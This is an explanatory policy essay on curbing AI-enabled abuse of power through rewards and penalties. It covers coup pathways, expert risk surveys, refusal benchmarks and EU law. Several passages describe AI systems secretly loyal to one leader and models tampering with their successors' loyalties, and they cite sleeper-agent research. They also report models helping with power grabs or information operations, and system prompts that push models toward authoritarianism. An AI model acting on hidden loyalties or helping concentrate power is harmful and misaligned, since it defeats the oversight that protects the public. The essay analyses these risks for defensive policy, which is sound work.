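# Combining Incentives and Restrictions to Limit AI-Enabled Abuse of Power

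## Power concentration through AI and the two kinds of policy tool

AI-enabled power concentration occurs when artificial intelligence gives one actor or a small group power over many others that is hard to contest or reverse. For example, a head of state could replace civil servants, intelligence analysts and eventually soldiers with AI systems that obey only the head of state. No official could then leak, stall or refuse an order. A chief executive could do much the same by replacing engineers, lawyers and senior managers with AI systems that answer to nobody else. To prevent this, governments can forbid and punish certain conduct, reward restraint, or do both.

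Staff matter because leaders have rarely been able to act alone. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have relied on military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might challenge them, and that company leaders have relied on boards and executives in a similar way. Anthropic similarly argues, in the document that sets out the intended values of its AI model Claude, that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands" and fail when enough of those hands refuse. The number of people needed can be very large. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A leader has to pay these people, persuade them, or at least not outrage them, and sufficiently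 capable AI systems would remove that need.

Nobody holds power on this scale today. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. The inputs to AI are more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, and report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An actor in such a position might move towards seizing power through automated armed forces, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, or sheer wealth.

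### Power, concentration and abuse

Stead and Hobbs, adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. It can be political, economic, military or epistemic (control over what people know and believe). *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) uses a slightly different list: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. It also treats some AI systems as holders of power in their own right, alongside people, the state and enterprises. That may prove useful for redesigning institutions, but a fine or a contract can only influence someone who has money, liberty or business to lose, so both kinds of policy tool must still target the person or organisation that gives the orders.

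Power is concentrated when few actors hold a large share of it. Stead and Hobbs consider the concentration extreme only when AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched.

Abuse of power is a narrower concept than power concentration. It means using a position or a capability to override the rights of others or the legal limits on one's own authority. A company that wins most of a market because its model is better has gained power without wronging anyone. EU competition law already makes this distinction. Under the rules described in the European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2013), a dominant position is not in itself illegal, and a company with less than 40% of a market is unlikely to hold one. But a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to distort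 competition. It breaks the law if, for example, it sells at a loss to drive out rivals or refuses to supply an input that others cannot do without. An AI developer could be in a position to do the latter if its competitors' products depended on its model.

The line is harder to draw outside markets. Anthropic's document gives three tests of whether an attempt to gain or use power is legitimate: whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether the power stays subject to checks such as courts, elections and a free press, and whether the actor proceeds openly. A president who automates the tax office under a statute, with auditors free to inspect the system, passes all three. A president who secretly has the army's AI systems trained to obey one person fails all three, even if the army has not yet acted. Critics writing in Lawfare object that Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy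 and plays down where the power to shape AI behaviour really lies. The objection is fair when applied to the company's own authority, but weaker against the tests, which restate familiar ideas about constitutional government.

Even if concentration alone is not abuse, a government that waits for abuse may act too late. A group whose position is secure has little reason to go on serving anyone else's interests, as 80,000 Hours argues, and the people willing to seize power may well have other bad traits. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer on AI legislation, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) make the general point that prevention is worth more when a harm is hard to reverse, as entrenched power is almost by definition.

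Sources also disagree about whether concentration harms people before anyone misuses it. In Stead and Hobbs's view, harm follows only once an actor uses the power to disempower others. 80,000 Hours gives weight to the view that people lose something important when they have no say, even under a benevolent ruler. It also concedes that concentration could lower some other risks, because a sole AI developer would have no competitors and so less reason to skimp on safety, and fewer actors would hold dangerous capabilities. The competition-law pattern therefore looks sensible for AI too, with extra duties and early checks for actors who hold concentrated power, and punishment for those who abuse it.

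### Restrictive and incentive-based instruments

Public policy researchers often sort government tools into carrots, sticks and sermons, meaning economic means, regulation and information, after a 1998 book of that name. Olejniczak and colleagues (2025) call the typology foundational but found that only 7 of 20 leading articles that cited the book applied it directly. They propose adding behavioural tools such as nudges. Sermons and nudges can do little about a leader who knows exactly what the AI systems are for, so the choice here is mostly between carrots and sticks.

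A restrictive tool forbids, caps or requires some conduct and penalizes violations. Curl and Rozenshtein describe two that already apply to AI. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since late 2022, and nearly all US states prohibit nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

An incentive-based policy tool rewards desired conduct without requiring it. Public procurement can do this because companies compete on the criteria government agencies use to choose what to buy. A subsidy for safety work is another example. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes an AI provider that sells other firms access to its model. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. In this analysis, a subsidy funded by the regulator raises both safety investment and profits. Audits and fines also raise safety investment and need no extra public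 funds, but they reduce the profits from adopting AI and so might slow adoption.

Several common tools fall between the two kinds, and the best known is the fine. Economists see a fine as a price. In their standard model, the ideal fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection, so anyone whose gain exceeds the harm goes ahead and pays. For lawyers, a fine backs up a prohibition, and paying it does not make the conduct acceptable. In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) defines a sanction as a punishment for doing what is forbidden and a price as a charge for doing what is permitted. Cooter observes that many people treat a parking fine as the cost of a convenience, but a drunk-driving fine as a response to something nobody should do at all.

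The lawyer's reading is better for abuse of power. A would-be autocrat may value control of a country more than any sum a court could impose, but that doesn't justify letting them take control in exchange for payment. A price may be adequate for lesser matters, such as late paperwork on a safety test.

Liability for harm is closer to a price. A developer may release a system without asking anyone, and pays if the system injures someone.

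A withheld benefit is ambiguous in another way. The same legal condition can be an offer to one firm and a threat to another, depending on whether the firm already has the benefit and how easily it could do without it. Suppose a government awards contracts only to AI companies that let outsiders inspect their models for hidden loyalties. A small firm that has never sold to the government would see this as an offer, but a firm that earns half its revenue from such contracts would see it as a threat, because it would lose business it already has if it refused the inspection.

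### When compliance pays

Both kinds of tool act on the same calculation, which is why it makes sense to compare them at all. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, founded the economic approach in which offenders weigh gains against likely punishment. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, treats the expected punishment as roughly the punishment multiplied by its probability. With rewards added, an actor complies if

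R − C ≥ G − pF

Here R is the reward for complying, C is the cost of complying, G is the gain from abuse, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the actor incurs it, so pF is the expected penalty. The left side is the actor's payoff from complying, and the right side is the expected payoff from abuse. The condition assumes that an actor who abuses power forgoes the reward, keeps the gain even when caught, and cares only about the average outcome.

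In an illustrative case, the reward is 20, the cost of complying is 10, the gain from abuse is 100 and the chance of a penalty is 0.2. Compliance is then worth 20 − 10 = 10.

| Penalty F | Expected penalty pF | Value of abuse, G − pF | Value of compliance, R − C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 40 | 10 | Abuse |
| 450 | 90 | 10 | 10 | Equal: the threshold |
| 500 | 100 | 0 | 10 | Compliance |

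A penalty three times the gain fails to deter the abuser, who escapes it four times out of five. Rearranging the condition gives the smallest penalty that works, (G + C − R) / p = 90 / 0.2 = 450.

The same formula shows how the tools substitute for each other. The penalty would have to reach 550 if there were no reward, and the reward would have to reach 110 if there were no penalty. That reward is more than the abuse is worth because it must also cover the cost of complying. Each unit of reward lowers the necessary penalty by five units, because the compliant actor is certain to receive the reward while the abuser faces only a one-in-five chance of the penalty. Better detection lowers the necessary penalty even more. If p rises to 0.4, the threshold falls from 450 to 225.

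Real actors do not behave as the formula predicts. Curl and Rozenshtein, drawing on research into criminal deterrence, report that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, whereas in the formula doubling p has the same effect as doubling F. They add that a company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. The condition also assumes that the enforcer will still be there afterwards, which an actor planning to capture the state has reason to doubt.

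### Incentives alone, restrictions alone, or both

Policy designers must decide whether to combine the two kinds of tool, how to assess the risk the policy is meant to reduce, and what to do about actors who respond to neither rewards nor penalties. There are serious arguments both for and against combining the tools.

One argument for relying on incentives alone is that regulators have limited knowledge. To write a rule in advance, they have to predict the harm, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule for a general-purpose technology may well be too broad. Price-like tools avoid some of this problem. A commentary from LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, defends liability as a cheap way to reduce risk under uncertainty without discouraging innovation. Restrictions also need a strong enforcer, which is awkward when the problem is concentrated power. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026),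 which borrows its approach from financial regulation, lists three dangers: companies may capture the regulator, the regulator may itself become the threat, and compliance costs may be so high that only the largest AI laboratories can afford them. A badly chosen restriction could therefore concentrate the industry further.

The first argument for using restrictions alone is that the gain, G, can be too large for rewards to match. No budget can outbid control of a government. In the worked example, if G rises from 100 to 10,000, the reward needed when there is no penalty rises to 10,010. Rewards also go to the actors whose power is the concern, and a large enough subsidy or contract makes a dominant firm more dominant. A moral objection is that paying an official or an executive not to subvert a constitution suggests that subverting it was an option with a price. Prohibition avoids that suggestion,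 and fines need no taxpayer subsidy.

The best argument for using both incentives and restrictions is that there is more than one problem to solve. Even a LawAI post that strongly favours liability says it cannot do everything. Liability addresses the imbalance in which AI developers and their customers take most of the benefits while third parties bear most of the risk. It does much less for safety research, a public good that helps competitors who did not pay for it, so subsidies have an obvious role there. Howlett, a scholar of policy design, rejects the carrots-versus-sticks framing because such blunt choices lead to oversimplified thinking about policy instruments.

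Legal limits on penalties are another reason to combine them with rewards. The European Commission can fine a company at most 10% of its annual turnover for abusing a dominant position. If the firm in the worked example had a turnover of 4,000, the largest possible fine would be 400. That is below the threshold of 450, so abuse would still be profitable. Raising the reward from 20 to 30 would lower the threshold to 400. EU procedure already combines rewards and penalties to some extent. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and if the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding without proving an infringement or imposing a fine. It can still fine the company later for breaking them.

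Combining incentives with restrictions has its own weaknesses. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that laboratories may improve their scores on the indicators a regulator watches without reducing the underlying risk, and may hide their progress if stricter rules await them at the next capability milestone. Tying money or contracts to those indicators would give laboratories more reason to do both. The case for combining the two therefore holds only where someone outside the company can check what it has done.

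## Assessing how AI could help a few people take or abuse power

Both sides of the compliance condition depend on who might abuse AI and how. A general who sends automated troops into parliament could gain control of a country, but would do so openly. A company whose models covertly slant their advice in its favour gains less at any one moment, and may go unnoticed. Before anyone can set a penalty or a reward, someone has to identify plausible routes to power, estimate how likely they are, and look for signs of them in existing AI systems, markets and laws.

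### Seizing control of a state

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy organisation Forethought, distinguishes two main types of coup in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers send units to occupy important buildings and announce that the old government has fallen. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their office one by one, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and had become authoritarian by 2020. Mature democracies have proved robust against military coups, but Davidson thinks they look much less robust against executive ones.

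A coup can succeed without the support of most of the army. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to succeed, because nobody wants to fight on the losing side. Plotters capture radio stations to create that expectation. A tenth of the army can prevail if the rest believe that everyone else has already changed sides. Similarly, if 10% of military AI systems secretly obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough.

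In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could make coups easier. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can also do physical work through robots. When they published, they considered such systems far beyond anything that existed.

One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which could arise even if nobody is planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances they will carry out illegal orders. In another scenario, a leading AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any lawful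 instruction. Some engineers want wider ethical limits, but managers refuse because the limits would slow the work. The system would then comply with unethical but legal requests, including one to tamper with the loyalties of the company's next model.

That kind of tampering creates a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Forethought considers company leaders the most worrying source of it. A chief executive whose staff are already obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models would do the same to their successors, until some of the descendants were running military equipment. No other human would have to know. Researchers have built small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, which is one reason to audit models for secret loyalties.

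Davidson also sees technical obstacles to this route. An army would probably run its drones and robots with hundreds of specialised systems rather than one general-purpose model. A secretly loyal model would have to design those systems so that a few people could control all of them. Contractors and less powerful AI systems might check the designs, and armies already guard against foreign spies inside their suppliers. A plotter would also have to trust that the AI was not pursuing some goal of its own.

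The remaining danger is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable models for themselves, citing security or productivity, and use them to develop weapons, break into military systems or find weak points in a constitution. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse. A head of state could use superior strategic advice to get loyal AI systems adopted, and a chief executive could use superior models to hide loyalties from auditors who have weaker tools. Exclusive access is the natural place for an assessor to start because it has fewer preconditions. A company can restrict access to its best model on the day it finishes training, whereas loyal and secretly loyal systems become dangerous once governments or armies have deployed them.

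### Gaining power through wealth and information

A government could become irrelevant without anyone seizing it. Governments that depend on taxing workers have a financial reason to keep those workers healthy and reasonably content. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if automation left AI companies paying most of the tax. Elections might continue, but officials would have more to fear from losing a company than from losing voters' support.

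In a more extreme version, one company or country becomes richer than everyone else combined. The leading developer would need to keep a lasting monopoly on advanced AI and outgrow the rest of the world for long enough to get there. The time required depends heavily on growth rates. If a company started with 1% of world output and the rest of the world grew at 3% a year, the company would reach 99% in about 39 years by growing at 30% a year, or in about 14 years by doubling every year. The slower case would give governments several electoral cycles to respond, if they still wanted to. 80,000 Hours calls these economic routes quite speculative.

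A small group could also interfere with what other people know. Companies and officials may hide what their AI can do. Progress may be so fast that only those with the best AI can follow it. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the company that built them, perhaps because nobody thought carefully about how training might skew them. A group with better AI could also tailor its lobbying to each legislator, even offering help with re-election. 80,000 Hours describes this kind of interference as the least studied route and doubts that it would be enough on its own.

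Control over information matters for policy even as a supporting factor, because it lowers the chance that an abuser is penalized and so weakens penalties for every other kind of abuse. In the earlier worked example, a 0.2 chance of being penalized meant the penalty had to be at least 450. If secrecy or manipulation cut that chance to 0.1, the penalty would have to be at least 900.

Wealth, information and force also reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, which makes a takeover easier, and a takeover brings more wealth and more control over what people hear.

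### Three tests applied to one scenario

Apex AI, an invented company in the 80,000 Hours article, shows how to apply Stead and Hobbs's three tests for an extreme case: acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment.

| Year | What happens | Relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex automates AI research and rivals follow within months. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under one council. Apex secures three of its nine seats and supplies its security, data analysis and AI advisers. | Acquisition |
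| 2032 | AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and unemployment rises. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and Paradox AI, and drops the idea when the council's models predict economic collapse. | Disempowerment |
| 2035 | AI systems from Apex and Paradox draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter the information that reaches officials and the public. | Entrenchment |

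Apex passes the acquisition test mainly because of its position on the council, where it was both a member and the supplier of the systems that advised the other members. Stead and Hobbs list uneven access to advanced AI as one way to acquire power, but Apex's technical lead would not have been enough, since its rivals were only months behind.

Disempowerment is clear by 2032, at least within the United States. Many people have lost the bargaining power that came with their jobs. Voters still elect a president, but the president cannot stop a merger that would put 60% of the computing power behind American AI in one company's hands. Whether a majority of people are disempowered depends on which population the assessor counts. Stead and Hobbs are concerned with global disempowerment, which the scenario reaches only around 2035, when the council's decisions shape world markets and determine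 which countries receive AI assistance.

Entrenchment is harder to establish. Several of the mechanisms that Stead and Hobbs describe are present: society depends on the AI systems, human labour has lost much of its value, and the American economy has tripled while others have stagnated. Others are missing or uncertain. Executives of two companies share control, so they could fall out, and nobody in the story tries to reverse the arrangement and fails. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a framework for analysing extreme AI risks, that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence. People who hand important decisions to AI may still be able to take them back, so the handover does not show that they have permanently lost control. For Apex, the crucial question would be whether the council could switch to another supplier's models.

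The clearest wrongdoing in the story is that the council's AI systems secretly favour Apex. There is no coup, and less advanced models cannot detect traces of this favouritism, so an assessor waiting for proof of abuse would probably never get it. The best opportunity to spot the risk came in 2029, when anyone reading the council's rules could have seen that one company would both sit on the council and supply its advice.

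### How likely experts think it is

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey on the subject. The researchers recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

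The experts put the average probability of catastrophic harm from power centralization at 18.0% if governments and organisations carried on as usual (95% interval 12.1% to 24.8%), and at 11% with "pragmatic" mitigations. Across the whole panel, 23.5% named power centralization among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

These numbers cover more than the probability of a dictatorship. The survey's category includes the "unfair distribution of benefits" as well as concentrated power, and its definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm on the scale of global democratic collapse. The 18% could therefore reflect both experts who expected a few companies to cause enormous economic losses and experts who expected authoritarian rule. Saeri and colleagues recognise that their thresholds may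 not be equally severe, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The figures also reflect beliefs rather than historical frequencies. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how accurate such experts tend to be. They may overestimate the risk. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and research on long-range forecasting has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although for a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. The difference in definitions must account for some of the gap between the tournament and survey estimates, but nobody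 knows how much.

The fall to 11% does not show whether prohibitions, subsidies or a mixture would work best, because participants were told only that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, and each expert could imagine a different set of policies. It does suggest that experts consider this risk fairly hard to reduce, since the estimate fell by about two-fifths, while the estimate for dangerous competition between AI developers fell by more than half. Saeri and colleagues attribute this partly to economies of scale in computing and to feedback between commercial and political power, which technical safeguards on a model do little to change.

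For most risks in the survey, experts gave the main responsibility for prevention to general-purpose AI developers and to governments and regulators. This is awkward in the case of a power grab, because these organisations include those most likely to attempt one.

Davidson gave a narrower estimate in the AXRP interview, putting the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% but immediately calling the figure "very made up". Davidson reasoned that a handful of companies will probably build superintelligent AI, and that their leaders face few effective checks and will probably use AI to increase their influence somewhat. Davidson thought it less likely that one of these leaders would do something as egregious as creating a secret loyalty, or that the scheme would work. Two uncertain steps at 40% each would give 16%, which Davidson treated as roughly in line with 10%. Davidson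 added that the total should perhaps be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government.

The interview gives no time limit for the 10%, but the description of another podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives it as the risk over the next 30 years. At a constant annual risk, that is about 1.7% in any five-year period. This conversion is crude, since the risk would surely change as AI improved, but it helps show why the 10% and the 18% neither confirm nor contradict each other. The 10% is for a coup in a single country over three decades, while the 18% is for many kinds of harm worldwide over five years. Neither can be substituted for *p* in the compliance condition, which is the chance that an abuser incurs the penalty. The estimates are high enough to justify preventive work, but a legislature cannot use them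 to decide how large a fine should be.

### What current models will help with

Tests of existing AI systems provide firmer evidence on the narrower question of whether a model will help a user who seeks power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) put 576 such requests to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. In some requests, the user wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, while in others the user wanted to reduce another party's power or take it for themselves. *PowerBench* also included 192 control requests that shifted no power but that a cautious model might still decline, such as requests for dark fiction or an explanation of how a type of scam works.

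| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Self-empowerment: the user gains, nobody loses | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment: another party loses, the user does not gain | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing: the user takes power from another party | 23.6% |
| Power grabbing from an individual | 13.8% |
| Power grabbing from a society | 41.3% |
| Control: no power shifts | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power-grabbing requests most often and self-empowerment requests least often. The refusal rate for power grabbing was 6.0 percentage points higher than the sum of the rates for self-empowerment and disempowerment, so the models seem to react to the combination of the two and not only to each part.

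On average, models refused to help with a power grab only slightly more often than they refused the control requests, which were sensitive for other reasons. Models that often refused one type of request also tended to refuse the other types. Much of the apparent resistance to power-seeking may therefore be general caution. The better evidence that models are sensitive to power is that the refusal rate rose from 13.8% to 41.3% as the target grew from one person to a society, with no similar trend for the control requests.

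Even at that scale, models gave substantive help with almost 59% of the requests. The requests mentioned no illegal or harmful methods, so this is less alarming than it sounds. A new political party that wins an election also takes power from someone, and a model that refused to help it would protect incumbents. But it matters a great deal here whether the user is a newcomer or already dominant, and the models showed little sensitivity to this. Martorell and colleagues detected no effect of this difference within any single type of request, although a modest one appeared when they pooled all the power-shifting requests.

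The test has other limits. Each user sent a single message, so the results don't show what a persistent person could eventually extract. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a preliminary check on eight models, turning it on lowered refusal on average, so the published rates may overstate how often a reasoning model would refuse. Average refusal ranged from about 1% to 35% between models, and a user can choose the most compliant one.

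A refusal stops only people who use the version of the model its developer supplies. Forethought worries about executives who can access versions without such safeguards. PowerBench is therefore more useful for assessing the risk from customers, campaigners and junior officials than the risk from the head of an AI company.

The 2026 study *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* takes a more direct approach, using 96 requests that involve openly authoritarian acts, twelve in each of eight categories, including military coups, election manipulation and ethnic persecution. It adds 144 political requests in English, Chinese and French to test whether rewording or translation gets around a refusal. Such tests complement PowerBench because a model might help with a vaguely worded power grab but still refuse to plan a coup.

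Instructions can also change how a model behaves. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States for authoritarian attitudes. A substantial share of the models' answers to psychological questionnaires were authoritarian, but the share was much smaller in more realistic tasks. A simple authoritarian system prompt (standing instructions that an operator gives a model before users interact with it) pushed 15 of the 17 towards promoting authoritarianism. Promoting authoritarianism is far less than acting as a robot army, but the result matters for the danger of AI staff loyal to one leader, because an organisation may be able to shift a model's political behaviour considerably without retraining it.

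AI could also help a few people control information. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers on more than 2,100 real information operations linked to authoritarian states. Most of the models assisted at least some of the time. Some invented details that made a false claim more harmful than the original, while others complied but toned the claim down. The benchmark measures whether models will write such material, not how many people it would persuade.

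### Market shares and other structural indicators

Refusal tests don't measure the resources needed for a power grab, so an assessor also needs to know who controls the inputs to AI. Nvidia has 83% of the AI chip market, and three American companies hold two-thirds of computing capacity. Stead and Hobbs report that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

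Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market equally concentrated. Nvidia's 83% share alone contributes 0.83² ≈ 0.69, so the chip market is at least as concentrated as one with 1.45 equal suppliers. The concentration of computing capacity is harder to calculate because the published figure gives only a combined share for three companies. Even if those three were equal in size and everyone else were tiny, ownership would be about as concentrated as in a market with seven equal owners.

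High shares show where a bottleneck is, but the danger may be elsewhere. TSMC could disrupt the whole industry by stopping production, but making chips does not give it control over the models that run on them. A developer with a small share of the world's computing power might be more dangerous if it had a much better model and kept it secret.

The dangers that Forethought describes suggest more specific things to monitor:

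- how far the leading developer's best internal model is ahead of its rivals' models;
- how many people can use that model without safeguards;
- how much of the work of training and checking new models the company has given to AI;
- how many independent suppliers provide AI to the armed forces, and how much of it one person can command.

Most of the information needed for this assessment is not public. Market analysts can estimate chip sales from outside, but only the company developing an unreleased model knows who has access to it. Requiring companies to disclose such facts may therefore help assessors more than another study of market shares would.

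Concentration measures can also miss abuse that is spread across many systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems that governments use, including Flock Safety's licence-plate readers, vans with live facial recognition, and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It finds that fragmented systems can contribute to authoritarianism as centralised ones can, and that their fragmentation lets them escape oversight. The cases show that a government could gain coercive power from many small purchases, none of which would look significant in a table of market shares. Six cases cannot establish how common the problem is, because much of the information about such systems is secret.

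### Whether safety frameworks and laws cover the risk

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that explain how they identify and control catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The frameworks focused on a few familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. Companies that take this approach could easily overlook the risk of a power grab by their own leaders.

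Internal governance was also weak. Only one company described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. For most risks this is poor management, but it is more serious for abuse of power because the people who decide what the company assesses may themselves pose the risk.

Some developers address abuse of power in their rules for models. Martorell and colleagues cite Anthropic's position that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's position that its models should not erode civic participation. These rules govern what a model does for its users, but they do not require the company to investigate whether its own executives could misuse a model.

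European law could cover AI-enabled abuse of power but does not name it as a specific risk. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* includes negative effects on democratic processes and economic security among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI. The accompanying code of practice asks signatories to identify such risks in two ways. The first, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), is a structured process for listing the risks a particular model might pose. The second is a set of four risks specified in the code, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation overlaps with control of information, but power concentration itself is not one of the four.

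Whether a company examines this risk therefore depends largely on how seriously the company takes the open-ended process, and a conscientious one would examine it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model the evaluation organisation wrote for a hypothetical developer, includes concentration of power among the risks to review. The framework draws mainly on the European code, which suggests that the code's general categories are broad enough to cover this risk.

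The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also counts senior management among possible insider threats, so a company cannot assume that security measures apply only to junior staff and outsiders. Its incident-reporting rules are less useful for detecting secret loyalties. Companies have between two and 15 days to report harms such as disrupted infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, deaths and violations of fundamental rights, so a secret loyalty that had not yet caused such harm might never trigger a report.

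The law is weaker outside the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were legally binding, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions targeted uses of AI systems almost four times as often as the systems' capabilities. Regulators can enforce a prohibition on use only after someone violates it, and a person who succeeds in using AI to seize power might remove the regulators before they can respond.

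The study leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. If a company's framework leaves out power concentration, this part of the law offers little protection against it. China's official classification of AI risks includes dangers to people's thinking and to ethics, but it too has no separate category for concentrated power.

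### Why power might stay distributed

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why power may remain dispersed without any special policy. AI may prove less useful for persuasion or research than many people expect, in which case no developer would gain a decisive lead. If performance came to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing power used to run a model, more companies could compete at the frontier. Voters, journalists, courts and rival elites would defend their own influence if they could see what was happening. Would-be plotters might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against them.

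The argument is strongest where competitors are close behind and the public can buy models nearly as good as those that companies use internally. It is weaker against a government that already controls the army, and competition may not last. In the Apex scenario, rivals were only months behind, but power became concentrated because the government responded to a foreign threat by bringing them all under one council. Existing institutions would also need time to react, and very rapid AI progress could leave them too little.

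An assessor can say which routes look plausible, who could take them and which preconditions already exist. Computing resources are already concentrated, and many models will help users take power from others. But an assessor has no sound basis for giving a precise probability of an AI-enabled coup, or for claiming that a particular set of rules would reduce it by a particular amount. A low refusal rate does not show that a coup is near. People who can bypass the safeguards remain a concern even when models refuse most harmful requests.

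Assessors should also estimate the risk separately for companies, political leaders and military commanders, because a measure that restrains one may strengthen another. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that government oversight makes a company takeover harder but could make a takeover by officials easier. Publishing a detailed account of how to seize power might give ideas to ambitious people or prompt rivals to move first. Audits by several independent bodies and disclosure about models are harder to misuse in this way. They would be worth having even if power stayed distributed, so a government can adopt them without first settling whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

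## Choosing what to prohibit and what penalties to attach

In the invented Apex scenario, Apex sat on the council that ran American AI development and also supplied the models that advised it. Those models secretly favoured the company. To prevent this, a legislature could have banned the use of AI to deceive the people it advises, or banned models capable of such deception. It could have made Apex disclose how its models behave and let outsiders test them. Or it could have forbidden any company from both sitting on the council and selling to it. The ban on deceptive use would have helped only after the models had slanted their advice and someone could prove it, whereas the rule against holding both roles could have applied in 2029, before any harm.

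### Banning a use

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, including several that would help a leader trying to control a population. The table lists three, based on the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Practice | What the act forbids | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rating people over time on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Scores with justified, proportionate consequences in the original context |
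| Predictive policing | Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Real-time biometric identification | Police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places | Searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; prevention of imminent threats to life and of terrorist attacks; finding suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

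These bans matter most for an executive coup, in which a leader removes checks one at a time. Live facial recognition would show which judges had met which journalists, and social scores would let a government punish critics without charging them with a crime. Article 5 also forbids using biometric data to infer a person's political opinions or trade union membership.

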